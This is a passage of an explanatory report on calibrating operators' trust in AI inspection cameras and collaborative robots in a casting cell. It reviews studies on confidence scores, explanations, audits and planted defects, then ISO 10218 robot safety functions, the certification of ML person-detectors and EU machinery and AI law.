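Making confidence scores more accurate might help operators more than improving how the scores are displayed. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary et al., 2025) compared ordinary softmax confidence with scores from a second neural network, which was trained to predict from an image classifier's extracted features whether its label was right (1) or wrong (0). On test images, softmax confidence was often high for wrong labels as well as right ones, while the learned scores mostly fell near 0 for wrong labels and near 1 for right ones.

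Temperature scaling and ensembles can also improve the scores. Temperature scaling adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single number, so it can correct general overconfidence but does not assess each image separately. An ensemble runs several independently trained models and uses their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, which takes more computation. The learned method takes little computation to run, but it must be trained on examples of the classifier's errors and may miss kinds of errors that those examples don't include.

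In the experiment, 16 engineers and scientists each worked through two sessions of 50 photographs of animals and vehicles. The classifier was right on 80% of images in both sessions, but used softmax confidence in one and learned self-assessment in the other. For each image it issued either a request for help or a statement that none was needed, and the person had five seconds to decide whether to step in and type the label. The person then saw the classifier's label, its confidence and an updated team score, and rated their trust.

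| Average per session, first round (8 people) | Softmax confidence | Learned self-assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong labels that the person let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Right labels that the person replaced needlessly | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Trust was about 34% higher with learned self-assessment in this round and about 52% higher in a second round with the other eight people. The paper's summary gives overall gains of about 40% in trust and 5% in team performance.

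Reliance clearly became more accurate, since over-reliance and under-reliance both fell by about half. It is harder to judge whether trust did too. Higher trust in the classifier's requests for help was justified, but higher trust in its labels would have been a mistake because they were no better, and a single trust rating cannot separate the two. People may also have done better by following better requests, without learning anything about when the classifier fails.

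Several features of the experiment would be missing in the casting cell. Participants could see at a glance whether a label was right, and the team score confirmed it. They could also supply the correct answer whenever the classifier prompted them. This probably explains how they beat the classifier's 80%. That result is unusual, since *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) reports that teams of people and AI seldom outperform the AI alone. In the casting cell, a worker prompted to judge a faint pore might do no better than the camera. The participants were also all experienced with AI and worked at HRL Laboratories, whose researchers developed the system and have applied for a patent on it.

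The rule for requesting help could also go wrong without feedback. In the first round, the classifier asked for help when its confidence fell below a threshold that began at 50%. The threshold dropped by five points whenever a person ignored a request and rose by five whenever a person stepped in uninvited. If a rushed worker on a casting line ignored requests, the classifier would gradually stop asking. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that no known method can guarantee accurate self-assessment, especially when a complex system faces a new situation.

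### Showing confidence only when it should help

Operators may soon stop noticing a confidence percentage that appears beside every casting, a thousand times a shift. In an earlier experiment by Okamura and Yamada, people who over-relied on a system did not change their behaviour while a reliability indicator was constantly in view, but did when an extra signal drew attention to it. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) presents Pred-RC, a method that displays a confidence score only when doing so is likely to improve reliance.

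Pred-RC uses a neural network, trained on other people's choices, to predict how likely a person is to give the current task to the AI. It makes one prediction without the confidence score (r₀) and one with it (r₁), and compares both with the AI's estimated chance of success (p). It shows the score if

|r₀ − p| − |r₁ − p| > threshold.

For example, suppose the AI has a 90% chance of success, and the person has a 50% chance of giving it the task without the score and an 80% chance with it. The score narrows the gap between the person's chance of relying on the AI and the AI's chance of success from 40 points to 10, so Pred-RC shows it. If the score would instead raise the person's chance of relying on the AI from 85% to 95%, the gap would stay at 5 points and Pred-RC would leave the score out.

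For each of 60 images of distorted characters, participants chose whether to read the characters themselves or leave them to an AI. The AI was right on half of the images and did much better on some image styles than others. In a comparison group that saw the AI's confidence scores on randomly chosen images, decisions got worse as the scores became rarer. Among the 52 people who used Pred-RC, which showed the scores selectively, the number of scores made little difference. Selective display therefore kept reliance about as accurate with fewer interruptions. The study did not measure trust as an attitude, and the comparison is weaker than in a fully randomised experiment because the researchers had collected the random group's data earlier.

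Pred-RC's target is also questionable. It tries to match the rate of reliance to the AI's chance of success, but someone who is right 60% of the time should give every task to an AI that is right 70% of the time, not 70% of them. This hardly mattered in the experiment, because most of the estimated chances were close to 0% or 100%. A bigger obstacle for a factory is that p is derived from the AI's confidence using labelled data, so Pred-RC could steer workers towards the wrong level of reliance after a distribution shift.

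### Explanations

A system can explain its actions instead of reporting its confidence as a number. In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people carried out a virtual military mission with a robot that left the planned route. Trust stayed stable among participants who heard the robot explain what it was doing and why, but fell among those who got no explanation. The detour turned out better than the original plan for half the participants and worse for the other half, and the outcome affected trust by a similar amount with or without explanations. The explanations therefore made trust higher and steadier, but not more sensitive to whether the robot had made a good choice.

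In visual inspection, the usual explanation is a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that supposedly drove the model's decision. Workers may find a heatmap convincing if it highlights a crack they can see, but the decision might have depended on something else. Jia and colleagues audited heatmaps of silicon wafer maps with a deletion test. They blanked out pixels step by step, starting with those the heatmap ranked most important, and tracked the model's confidence in its original answer. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence falls sharply in the early steps, so the average confidence across all steps is low.

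Their audit included two convolutional networks, the standard type of image classifier, with a heatmap method called Grad-CAM, which works backwards from the model's answer to the image regions that contributed to it. It also included a vision transformer, a newer type that divides an image into patches, with a method that follows how information flows between the patches. For comparison, Jia and colleagues used RISE, which hides random parts of an image 4,000 times and records how the model's answer changes. These are average confidences from one training run of each model, so lower is better:

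| Model | Its usual heatmap | Pixels in random order | RISE | Usual heatmap, with blurring instead of blanking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 (convolutional) | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| DenseNet121 (convolutional) | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| ViT-Tiny (transformer) | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.69 |

The usual heatmaps for the two convolutional networks were no better than a random ordering of pixels. ResNet18's heatmaps showed a nearly identical red blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. Yet both networks were more accurate than the transformer, whose heatmaps did much better in this test, so an accurate model can come with a meaningless explanation.

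The last column shows how much the ranking depends on the test. When the researchers blurred pixels instead of blanking them, the transformer's advantage disappeared. On photographs of manufactured objects such as metal nuts and carpets, the order changed again, and Grad-CAM outperformed RISE on the convolutional networks. The transformer's heatmaps overlapped most with the real defects in those photographs but scored worst among the usual heatmaps in the deletion test, so a heatmap can apparently mark a defect well without showing what drove the model's decision. Jia and colleagues recommend that anyone who deploys heatmaps report such tests alongside them.

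No operators took part in the audit, so it does not show how heatmaps affect trust. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap shows only what the model responded to, not whether its answer is right. When the camera misses a pore, a faithful heatmap would leave it uncoloured, and a worker who couldn't see the pore would notice nothing wrong.

### Testing whether a recommendation holds up

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a way to judge the grounds for relying on a large language model's recommendation between two options when no correct answer is available. Epistemic warrant is the range of circumstances over which a recommendation has support. Since nobody can observe it directly, they estimate it by asking the model related questions and seeing whether its preference changes.

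Suppose a model recommends a laptop over a tablet for college students. The procedure first repeats the question ten times, then rewords it, swaps the options or asks which is worse. If the preference changes in any of these tests, the recommendation has no warrant. The procedure then asks about narrower cases, such as engineering students. If the preference changes here, the warrant is conditional, because the answer depends on details the question left out. Finally, the procedure asks about broader or related cases, such as high-school students. A recommendation that changes only at this stage has basic warrant, and one that never changes has strong warrant.

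On 100 everyday questions, the share of recommendations without warrant ranged from 25% for the most capable of seven models to 81% for one of the weakest. The tests detected problems that the models' stated confidence did not reveal. Two models gave confidence ratings of 100% on whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, yet their preference changed when the question was repeated and again when it was reworded.

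Vardi and Sedoc checked the procedure against the judgement of experts, who had sorted 40 further questions into the four categories in advance. The procedure's category matched the experts' for 30% to 60% of questions, depending on the model, compared with 25% for guessing. On the original 100 questions, people who answered independently also tended to agree more when the warrant was stronger. But agreement is an imperfect measure of truth. For example, people split roughly 64 to 36 on whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact.

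The main weakness is that a model whose answers never change under questioning would get strong warrant for all of them, including the wrong ones. A limited set of questions can also miss the one that would have changed the answer. Vardi and Sedoc did not test whether people who see these ratings rely on recommendations more appropriately, so there is no evidence yet on whether the ratings would make trust more accurate or only raise or lower it.

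Nobody appears to have tried the procedure in a robot cell, but its first steps would be easy to adapt. A plant could photograph each casting twice, turning it slightly in between. When the verdicts differ, one of them must be wrong, so the camera's average error rate is at least half the rate of disagreement. If the verdicts differ on 6% of castings, the camera is wrong at least 3% of the time, and the plant can learn this without cutting any castings open. Consistent verdicts would prove much less, because a pore beneath the surface is invisible in both photographs and the camera would pass the casting twice. To find out how often that happens, the plant needs castings whose condition it has established by other means.

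## Creating feedback through audits and planted failures

A plant can find out which defects its camera misses by testing a random sample of passed castings or by sending castings with known defects down the line. The camera's flags reveal only the defects it catches. The plant must then decide what to tell the worker, and experiments show that people can draw the wrong conclusions even from accurate results.

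### Random audits

In a random audit, someone tests a random sample of the castings that passed inspection, for instance by X-raying one in 50. Testing only suspicious-looking castings would probably uncover more defects, but it would reveal little about the rest.

Suppose the true error rate among passed castings is p. The chance that n audited castings contain no defect is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

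(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives an exact upper bound on the rate of a harm that no patient in a medical trial has suffered. By the same calculation, after 100 audits without a defect, the plant can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. It needs about 1,400 audits without a defect to lower that bound to 0.21%, the casting camera's actual error rate. Auditing one in 50 of the parts the camera passes, or about 19 a shift, would take 75 shifts.

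The plant would also need luck to find no defects in 1,400 audits. If the true rate is 0.21%, the audits contain three defects on average, and the chance of finding none is only 5%. With three defects, the upper bound on the rate is about 0.55%. The plant would have an even chance of 1,400 clean audits only if the true rate were about 0.05%, a quarter of the figure it wanted to confirm.

The rule is also valid only if the audit reveals every defect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about drug trials, where a report of no side effects means little unless researchers looked for them thoroughly. If an X-ray shows only 80% of pores, the bound after 1,400 clean audits is 0.27%, not 0.21%. Having the worker who accepted the casting inspect it again would be a much weaker audit, because that worker would probably miss the same pore.

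Auditing low-confidence passes more often can make better use of the X-ray machine. Suppose the plant tests one in 10 of these passes and one in 100 of the rest. To estimate the total number of missed defects, it counts each defect found in the first group as 10 and each defect found in the second as 100. This helps if the camera's wrong passes tend to have low confidence scores. If parts with hidden pores get high scores, the estimate becomes less certain, because a single defect found by chance adds 100 to the total.

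### Planted defects

Audits are slow because defects are so rare among passed castings. The plant can get an answer sooner by mixing castings with known defects into those that the camera photographs, and counting how many it flags. The table compares the two methods when a dirty lens cuts the detection rate from 90% to 50%:

| | Random audits | Planted defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Castings tested | 280, over 15 shifts | 20 |
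| Rule for raising an alarm | At least 2 are defective | The camera misses at least 6 |
| Chance of an alarm after the fall | 80% | 98% |
| Chance of a false alarm before it | 12% | 1% |

Planted defects also provide an estimate of the camera's detection rate, which the worker can use with the tally of flags to estimate how many real defects the camera missed. If the camera flags 90% of planted defects and the worker confirms 18 real defects among its flags in a shift, about 20 were present (18 / 0.9), so the camera missed about 2.

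The estimate is accurate only if the camera catches planted defects at the same rate as real ones. Suppose engineers drill neat holes in sound castings, and the camera flags 98% of these but only 90% of real defects. The plant would calculate that there were 18.4 defects a shift and that the camera missed 0.4 of them, when it actually missed 2.

X-raying a batch before it reaches the camera and keeping every defective casting gives a fairer sample than using the scrap bin or customer returns. The scrap bin is convenient, but the camera has already flagged the castings in it. Customer returns are biased the other way, because the camera has missed each of them once. At a 2% defect rate, 1,000 X-rays would yield about 20 defective castings, which the plant could reuse until its alloy or typical defects changed.

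Airports already plant targets in this way. Threat image projection, which many countries require, adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of real baggage, and screeners learn right after responding that the threat was artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of these images. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic because the threat lay at an odd angle, seemed to pass through another object, or was somewhere no terrorist would have put it. In interviews, they often complained about threats in plain view, such as a gun on top of a small purse. This problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray and 8% of those with bags.

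Screeners at the airport detected 88% of planted threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that this figure probably overstates how many real threats the screeners would detect, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. The score is still useful for comparing screeners, since those who find more planted threats also do better in a certification test. A camera's score on planted castings could likewise reveal a sudden drop in performance, even if it overstated the detection rate every week.

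### Searching for rare defects

Planted defects might also help workers find real ones by making defects less rare. Only about 0.2% of passed castings are defective, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) reports that people detect a smaller share of targets and look at fewer objects in each image when 2% of images contain a target than when 50% do.

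*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which people still missed rare targets when they had to wait before answering, or when an eye tracker showed them which areas they had not yet looked at. Planted targets helped in the paper's new experiments, where students searched for a letter among similar shapes.

In one of these experiments, 81 students looked for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of 150 ordinary displays. The researchers then mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a target, which was the same letter in four-fifths of them. Detection of that letter in the ordinary displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In another experiment, people were no better than before at finding a letter that never appeared in the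 extra displays. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, which may explain these results. A factory that planted only surface cracks might therefore leave its workers no better at spotting the faint signs of a pore.

Becker and colleagues found that planted targets helped even when students did not learn which displays were planted. They conclude that the main effect is to make targets seem more common. In the casting cell, this could make workers more vigilant but their trust less well calibrated. If the factory added nine defective castings to those the camera passed during a shift, a worker could come across 11 defective castings instead of 2 and think the camera is far worse than it is. The factory could prevent this by identifying each planted casting as soon as the worker had accepted or rejected it. In the experiment, such feedback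 did not reduce the benefit of planting targets.

The experiments planted targets far more densely than a factory could. A quarter of the displays in that block were extras, which would mean about 300 planted castings a shift. Evidence from airports is closer to real work. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose and screeners found the job more engaging at airports that adopted threat image projection. But the system's performance data are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how large the benefit is.

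### Staged failures and late results

For gestures and movement, the plant can stage harmless failures, as Legler and Bullinger suggested after their heavy-robot experiment. For example, the robot might ignore a raised palm while moving slowly with every safety function active. This would show what share of failures workers notice. If they notice 4 of 20 staged failures and report real ones in 2% of cycles, the true failure rate is about 10%, though with so few staged failures anything from 5% to 25% is plausible. The plant should tell workers immediately that a failure was staged so that they do not count it against the robot.

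Late results are also worth passing on. When a leak test finds a pore, the plant can use the casting's serial number to look up the camera's decision and send the result, with the original photograph, to the worker who fitted the part. If the plant reports only failures, the worker hears about at most 2 wrong passes a shift and none of the 931 correct ones. Each report should therefore include the total number of passes, and audits can add examples of correct passes.

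People may still seldom change their opinion of an AI when they see its individual results. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 cases, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. Their estimate did not change in 67.3% of cases, though it was more likely to change when the result was surprising.

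Leaving an estimate unchanged is less stubborn than it sounds. Someone who puts the AI's accuracy at 90%, based on the equivalent of ten earlier cases, should raise the estimate by only about one percentage point after a correct answer, which many people would round to zero. After a wrong answer, they should lower it by about eight points. Biswas and colleagues also caution that an unchanged answer does not prove an unchanged belief. A running total beside each new result might make gradual changes easier to see, but plants would need to test this.

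### Do results matter more than explanations?

*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared outcome feedback with explanations in two online experiments, with 800 and 711 people. Participants estimated the chance that a couple who had met at a speed date would want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some also saw a chart of the factors that most affected the AI's estimates, either in general or for that couple. Half the participants learned each couple's decision before moving on to the next couple.

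The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate).

Someone who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and settles on 60% gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Outcome feedback raised this weight by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. Explanations raised it by 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations, and only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant.

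The effects on accuracy were smaller. The next table shows how much the average error fell after people saw the AI's estimate, with both experiments combined:

| Explanation | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.6% | 18.5% |
| General | 17.0% | 22.1% |
| For each couple | 15.8% | 21.4% |

Feedback significantly improved accuracy in the first experiment but not in the second, and explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy in either. The improvement does not show that participants learned when to follow the AI, because the AI was more accurate than they were on average, so following it more should have helped anyway. Among participants who saw no explanation, those with feedback also made larger mistakes when the AI misled them. Their error on the estimates that got worse rose by 72%, compared with 62% without feedback.

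Feedback can also make people too cautious. In an exploratory analysis, Ahn and colleagues found that people who had followed the AI to a worse answer gave its advice less weight when judging the next couple, and their next estimate tended to be less accurate. That caution would have been useful with a bad adviser. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, some assistants always gave wrong answers, and students became warier of them only if they learned the results. A worker told about a missed pore therefore also needs to know whether it was one miss in 50 passes or one in 5,000.

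### Training people on the model's mistakes

Showing workers examples of the camera's errors seems a natural way to teach them its limits. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a more active version with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. An AI that was right 80% of the time advised them on two sets of ten reviews. Between the sets, three groups "debugged" the AI on eight reviews. They marked its advice as right or wrong, corrected the words it had highlighted as reasons, and then saw the right answers. A fourth group judged the same eight reviews as usual, without feedback.

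Debugging did not improve people's estimates of the AI's accuracy. Across the three debugging groups, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, and people switched to the AI's answer in 28% of disagreements, down from 34%. Switching fell more, from 39% to 29%, in the group that saw the AI's mistakes first. He et al. suggest that a bad first impression may have made people less willing to rely on the AI.

The choice of examples may matter as much as their order. The AI was wrong on half of the debugging reviews, compared with a fifth of the other reviews, so participants had reason to think less of it. Fatigue is another possible explanation, because the session lasted 51 minutes on average and the changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the four groups. A plant that trains workers on the camera's worst errors should at least tell them how rare those errors are.

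Workers may also correct the camera's mistakes during production, so that engineers can use the corrections to retrain it. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) tested how giving corrections affects trust. In the study, 153 people reviewed 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly marked human faces. Everyone judged whether the marks were right. One group also corrected them, and believed that the system would learn from the corrections. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

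In a study by Honeycutt and colleagues, people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, regardless of how its accuracy changed. The researchers, who had expected corrections to raise trust if the system improved, suggest that fixing an error makes it more memorable.

Their follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), gives weaker support. They combined some of the original data with new participants to separate the effect of making corrections from that of believing the system was learning. Among these 107 people, neither significantly affected trust or estimates of accuracy. Those who made corrections did take a more negative view of how the system had changed, though its accuracy was 80% throughout. In two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, correcting the words that a program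 had used to classify textbook passages did not affect participants' trust.

The paper's abstract still says that corrections lower trust in objective tasks whether or not the system improves, but only the 2020 experiment tested a system whose accuracy changed. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the different results for text to its more subjective corrections, though the tasks differed in other ways too. Deciding whether a casting has a crack is closer to marking faces than to correcting text, so the risk that corrections will lower trust is worth taking seriously. The risk is greater in the cell because workers would mostly correct false alarms, which already dominate their impression of the camera.

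### Lost output, testing and blame

Audits take time and sometimes destroy good parts. At two minutes each, 1,400 X-rays take about 47 hours. Getting the same evidence by cutting open castings worth €30 each would cost €42,000. Running 20 planted castings takes only about ten minutes of line time, but the camera would pass about 2 of them, doubling the number of defective castings that reached the worker that shift. The plant therefore needs a reliable way to remove every planted casting before assembly. Adding pictures of defects to the camera's photographs would avoid this danger, but the camera might respond to signs of editing that real defects lack.

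Workers may object that planted defects mean they are being tested on every shift. At many airports, screeners who miss too many planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they can return to work. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might then look for signs that an image is artificial instead of looking for real threats. Scores based on only a few planted defects would also be unfair. A worker who finds 80% of defects has a 12% chance of finding six or fewer out of ten, so a pass mark of seven would regularly send competent people for retraining.

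Late results carry the greatest risk of blame because they connect a defective product to a named person. A worker who fits a casting with an invisible pore has usually made a reasonable decision, given odds of 1 in 466 and less than 29 seconds to decide. If the result could lead to discipline, the worker would have good reason to pull far more castings than the defect rate justifies, or to resist the record-keeping that makes the feedback possible. The plant could reduce that pressure by sending individual results only to the worker and giving managers totals for the whole line. It could also mark on each report whether the defect was visible, so that the worker knows whether looking harder could have helped.

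## Safety functions, standards and legal duties

Better feedback can help a worker decide which castings to inspect, but it can't keep the worker's hand clear of a moving arm. Robot standards limit reduced-speed operation to 250 millimetres per second. If a worker glances down to line up a bolt, an arm moving at that speed may close the gap between hand and casting in less than a second.

Even an alert worker would be an unreliable safeguard. If the arm made a dangerous unexpected movement once in 10,000 cycles, a worker who handles 200,000 castings a year would face 20 of these movements. Someone who got out of the way 95% of the time would still be hit about once a year. The movements would also be about ten shifts apart, and people tend to watch a machine less closely when nothing goes wrong. Seeing a fault may not keep a worker safe either. When the gesture control failed in Legler and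 Bullinger's model factory, in nearly half of the cases people without a status display started work while the arm was still moving.

### Protection that does not depend on trust

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the complete application, including the gripper, workpiece and surrounding equipment. The 2025 edition incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for collaborative work. A member of the responsible ISO committee summarises the changes in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The standard allows people to share a space with a moving robot in three ways: hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting.

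In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance between person and robot, and the controller slows or stops the arm before they can collide. The table applies Borboni and colleagues' stopping-distance formula to a person walking towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second. It assumes that the arm brakes at 5 metres per second squared and that the measured positions could be off by 20 centimetres in total.

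| Arm speed | Automatic stop, 0.1-second reaction | Worker presses a button, 1-second reaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 metre per second | 0.88 m | 3.22 m |
| 0.25 metres per second | 0.47 m | 2.14 m |

Slowing the arm nearly halves the distance that an automatic stop needs, but a worker who has to press a button would still need more than two metres.

Power and force limiting allows the arm to touch people but limits the force and pressure of the contact. The standard distinguishes transient contact, in which the body part can move away, from quasi-static contact, in which the body part is clamped. Force limits matter most for broad contact, such as with a padded arm, and pressure limits for sharp edges. If the arm pushes with 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kilograms, through a pad of 10 square centimetres, the pressure is 10 newtons per square centimetre. The same force through a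 casting's edge with a contact area of half a square centimetre would produce 20 times the pressure.

A robot arm that is harmless when empty can be dangerous when it carries a casting. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can validate only an application as collaborative, not a robot. A worker who feels safe because the arm has rounded surfaces may be overlooking hazards from the rest of the application, such as the load.

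A protective stop halts the robot when a device such as a laser scanner detects a person, while an emergency stop depends on someone pressing a button. Engineers rate the reliability of these functions by performance level (PL), from a to e, or by safety integrity level (SIL). PL d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours on average, PL c up to three and PL b up to ten. IBF Solutions lists these default levels:

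| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency stop | Stops all dangerous machine functions | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Stops the dangerous functions that a protective device controls | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Holds the robot to a set speed of at most 250 mm per second | PL d or SIL 2 |

The automatic stop has to be more reliable than the button, which makes sense if the button is only a backup.

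The previous edition, from 2011, required PL d for all safety-related controls. The new one sets a level for each function and lets designers depart from it after a more thorough risk assessment. It also creates a class of very weak robots that usually need only PL b. ISO marks the annex with these levels as normative, meaning it is part of the requirements, although IBF Solutions calls it informative, meaning it only gives guidance. The annex on separation distances is also normative, while the one with contact limits is informative. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, Part 1 required just a few safety functions in 2011 and now requires more than 20.

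In the EU, a machine that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave the new ISO 10218 this status on 7 September 2026, but only under the old Machinery Directive, which expires on 20 January 2027.

The United States has adopted the same technical rules as a national standard. Schirn (2025), in *What’s New in the ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*, describes the American version as harmonised with both parts of ISO 10218:2025. Such standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them binding. Canada was preparing its own version in early 2025, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

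### Why it is hard to certify a person-detector

A camera with an ML model could in principle trigger the protective stop, but its developers would have to show that it fails dangerously no more than about once in a million hours. The usual methods for showing this are poorly suited to ML.

Engineers can estimate how often a relay fails from test data on its parts, and they can install two so that one fault does not disable the stop. But a machine-learning model that overlooks a kneeling person in grey overalls will probably do so every time, and so will an identical copy on a second computer. Safety standards for ordinary software deal with design mistakes mainly by prescribing how engineers specify, write and check the code. Nobody writes a neural network's rules by hand, so a reviewer has no line of code to compare with the specification.

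Direct testing takes too long. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one failure per million hours, developers would need about three million hours of operation without a failure, by the same calculation as for audits of castings. That is more than 340 years for one cell. A thousand cells running around the clock could accumulate those hours in about four months if the model, the cameras and the working conditions stayed the same. Retraining the model or giving workers new uniforms could make the evidence obsolete.

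Someone would also have to notice every failure. When the detector misses a person who then walks away unhurt, nothing reveals the error. An accident-free record may therefore show only that nobody was in a dangerous position while the detector was failing. To count the misses, developers need an independent sensor that records when a person is present.

A model's accuracy on test images doesn't establish how likely it is to miss a person for long enough to cause danger. If the model finds the person in 99.99% of images and the camera takes ten images a second, it will miss the person in an average of 3.6 images during every hour that someone is present. A single miss does little harm if the next image triggers the stop, so suppose danger arises only after five misses in a row. If the misses were independent, the probability of five in a row would be 1 in 10^20. But successive images of someone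 kneeling still are nearly identical, so a model that misses the person in the first may well do so in the next four. If misses always came in such runs, the probability would be close to 1 in 10,000. Developers can't tell from accuracy alone where their model lies between these extremes.

### A conventional safety layer around the model

The usual solution is to keep the ML model out of the safety function. In the casting cell, a conventional laser scanner could monitor the area around the arm, a safety controller could limit the arm's speed, and force sensing could stop the arm on contact. The movement-prediction model would choose the arm's path within those limits. It could slow the arm or stop it early, but it could not raise the speed limit or cancel a stop. If it failed to predict a worker's reach, the worker might have to wait or feel a bump, but the conventional safeguards would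 still prevent an injury.

This matters even more for newer foundation models that control the arm directly. Kube and colleagues list safety gating, which limits what a model's output can make the robot do, among the industrial constraints on these models.

The conventional layer reduces productivity somewhat. A simple laser scanner detects that something is in its zone but can't identify it, so the robot stops for a passing trolley as well as for a person. Thirty needless stops of ten seconds each would halt the line for five minutes a shift, and frequent stops tempt people to bypass the scanner. An ML model could recognise the trolley and let the robot continue. But a mistake by a model that can override the scanner could injure someone, so the model becomes part of the safety function and its developers face the certification problem again. Most of the productivity that ML could add to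 the safety system would come from this use, which is the hardest to certify.

### EU law on AI in machinery

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Software that fulfils a safety function can be a safety component under this law.

Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but six categories always need an outside assessor. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, one category is safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Another is machines that have such systems built in. It is less clear whether the wording covers a detector that learned from examples during development but no longer changes once in the factory.

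A category belongs on this list if it presents a serious risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. ML person-detectors seem to meet both of these conditions. The European Commission must also consider known accidents and serious "close calls" when it reviews the list. Reports of these would rarely include a detector's silent misses, because people can't report a near miss they did not notice.

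The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added further requirements. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a certain type of regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs outside assessment. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, only a few of the Act's provisions now apply directly to high-risk AI in machines. These include the provision that classifies it as high-risk, but not Article 14, on human oversight.

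The Commission has to put matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from the EU's Council, describes the Commission as "empowered" to do this, but the legal text makes it a duty. The main dates are:

| Date | What changes |
| --- | --- |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation 2026/1744 enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive |
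| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to stand-alone systems, for example in employment |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules start to apply to AI in other regulated products, and the new machinery requirements must apply by this date |

For the first year and a half of the Machinery Regulation, its general health and safety requirements will therefore apply to AI in machines, but the requirements modelled on the AI Act may not.

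The casting camera probably falls outside the high-risk rules. Under the European Union's amendment, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The camera's status is fairly clear if the castings are for garden furniture. If they are for brakes, a missed pore could kill a driver, but the camera is part of the machine that makes the brake rather than part of the brake, so lawyers could argue about whether the exception applies. Even if it does, the camera is high-risk only if the product must also undergo outside assessment.

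### Was the change necessary?

The main argument for the change is that manufacturers should not have to prove the same thing twice. The explanation *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives the example of a vision system that detects people. Its manufacturer might have needed one assessment of the AI component under the AI Act and another of the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. Under the change, one assessment should in principle be enough.

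The AI Act already had ways to limit this duplication. According to the recitals of the amending regulation, which give the reasons for it, manufacturers could build the assessment of AI risks into their existing risk and quality management, and the AI Act complements product laws without duplicating them. If so, better guidance might have solved much of the problem. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had wanted to move all the listed product laws in the same way, but the final text moved only machinery.

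KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from the German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, says the machinery amendment came at short notice and long remained contentious. One reason for concern is that the lawmakers removed known requirements before anyone had written their replacements. The new rules must "reflect" the relevant parts of the AI Act and provide a consistent level of protection, but the Commission will decide what that means in detail. Parliament and the Council can block its text, normally within two months, but cannot rewrite it. EUROGIP also says the real effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

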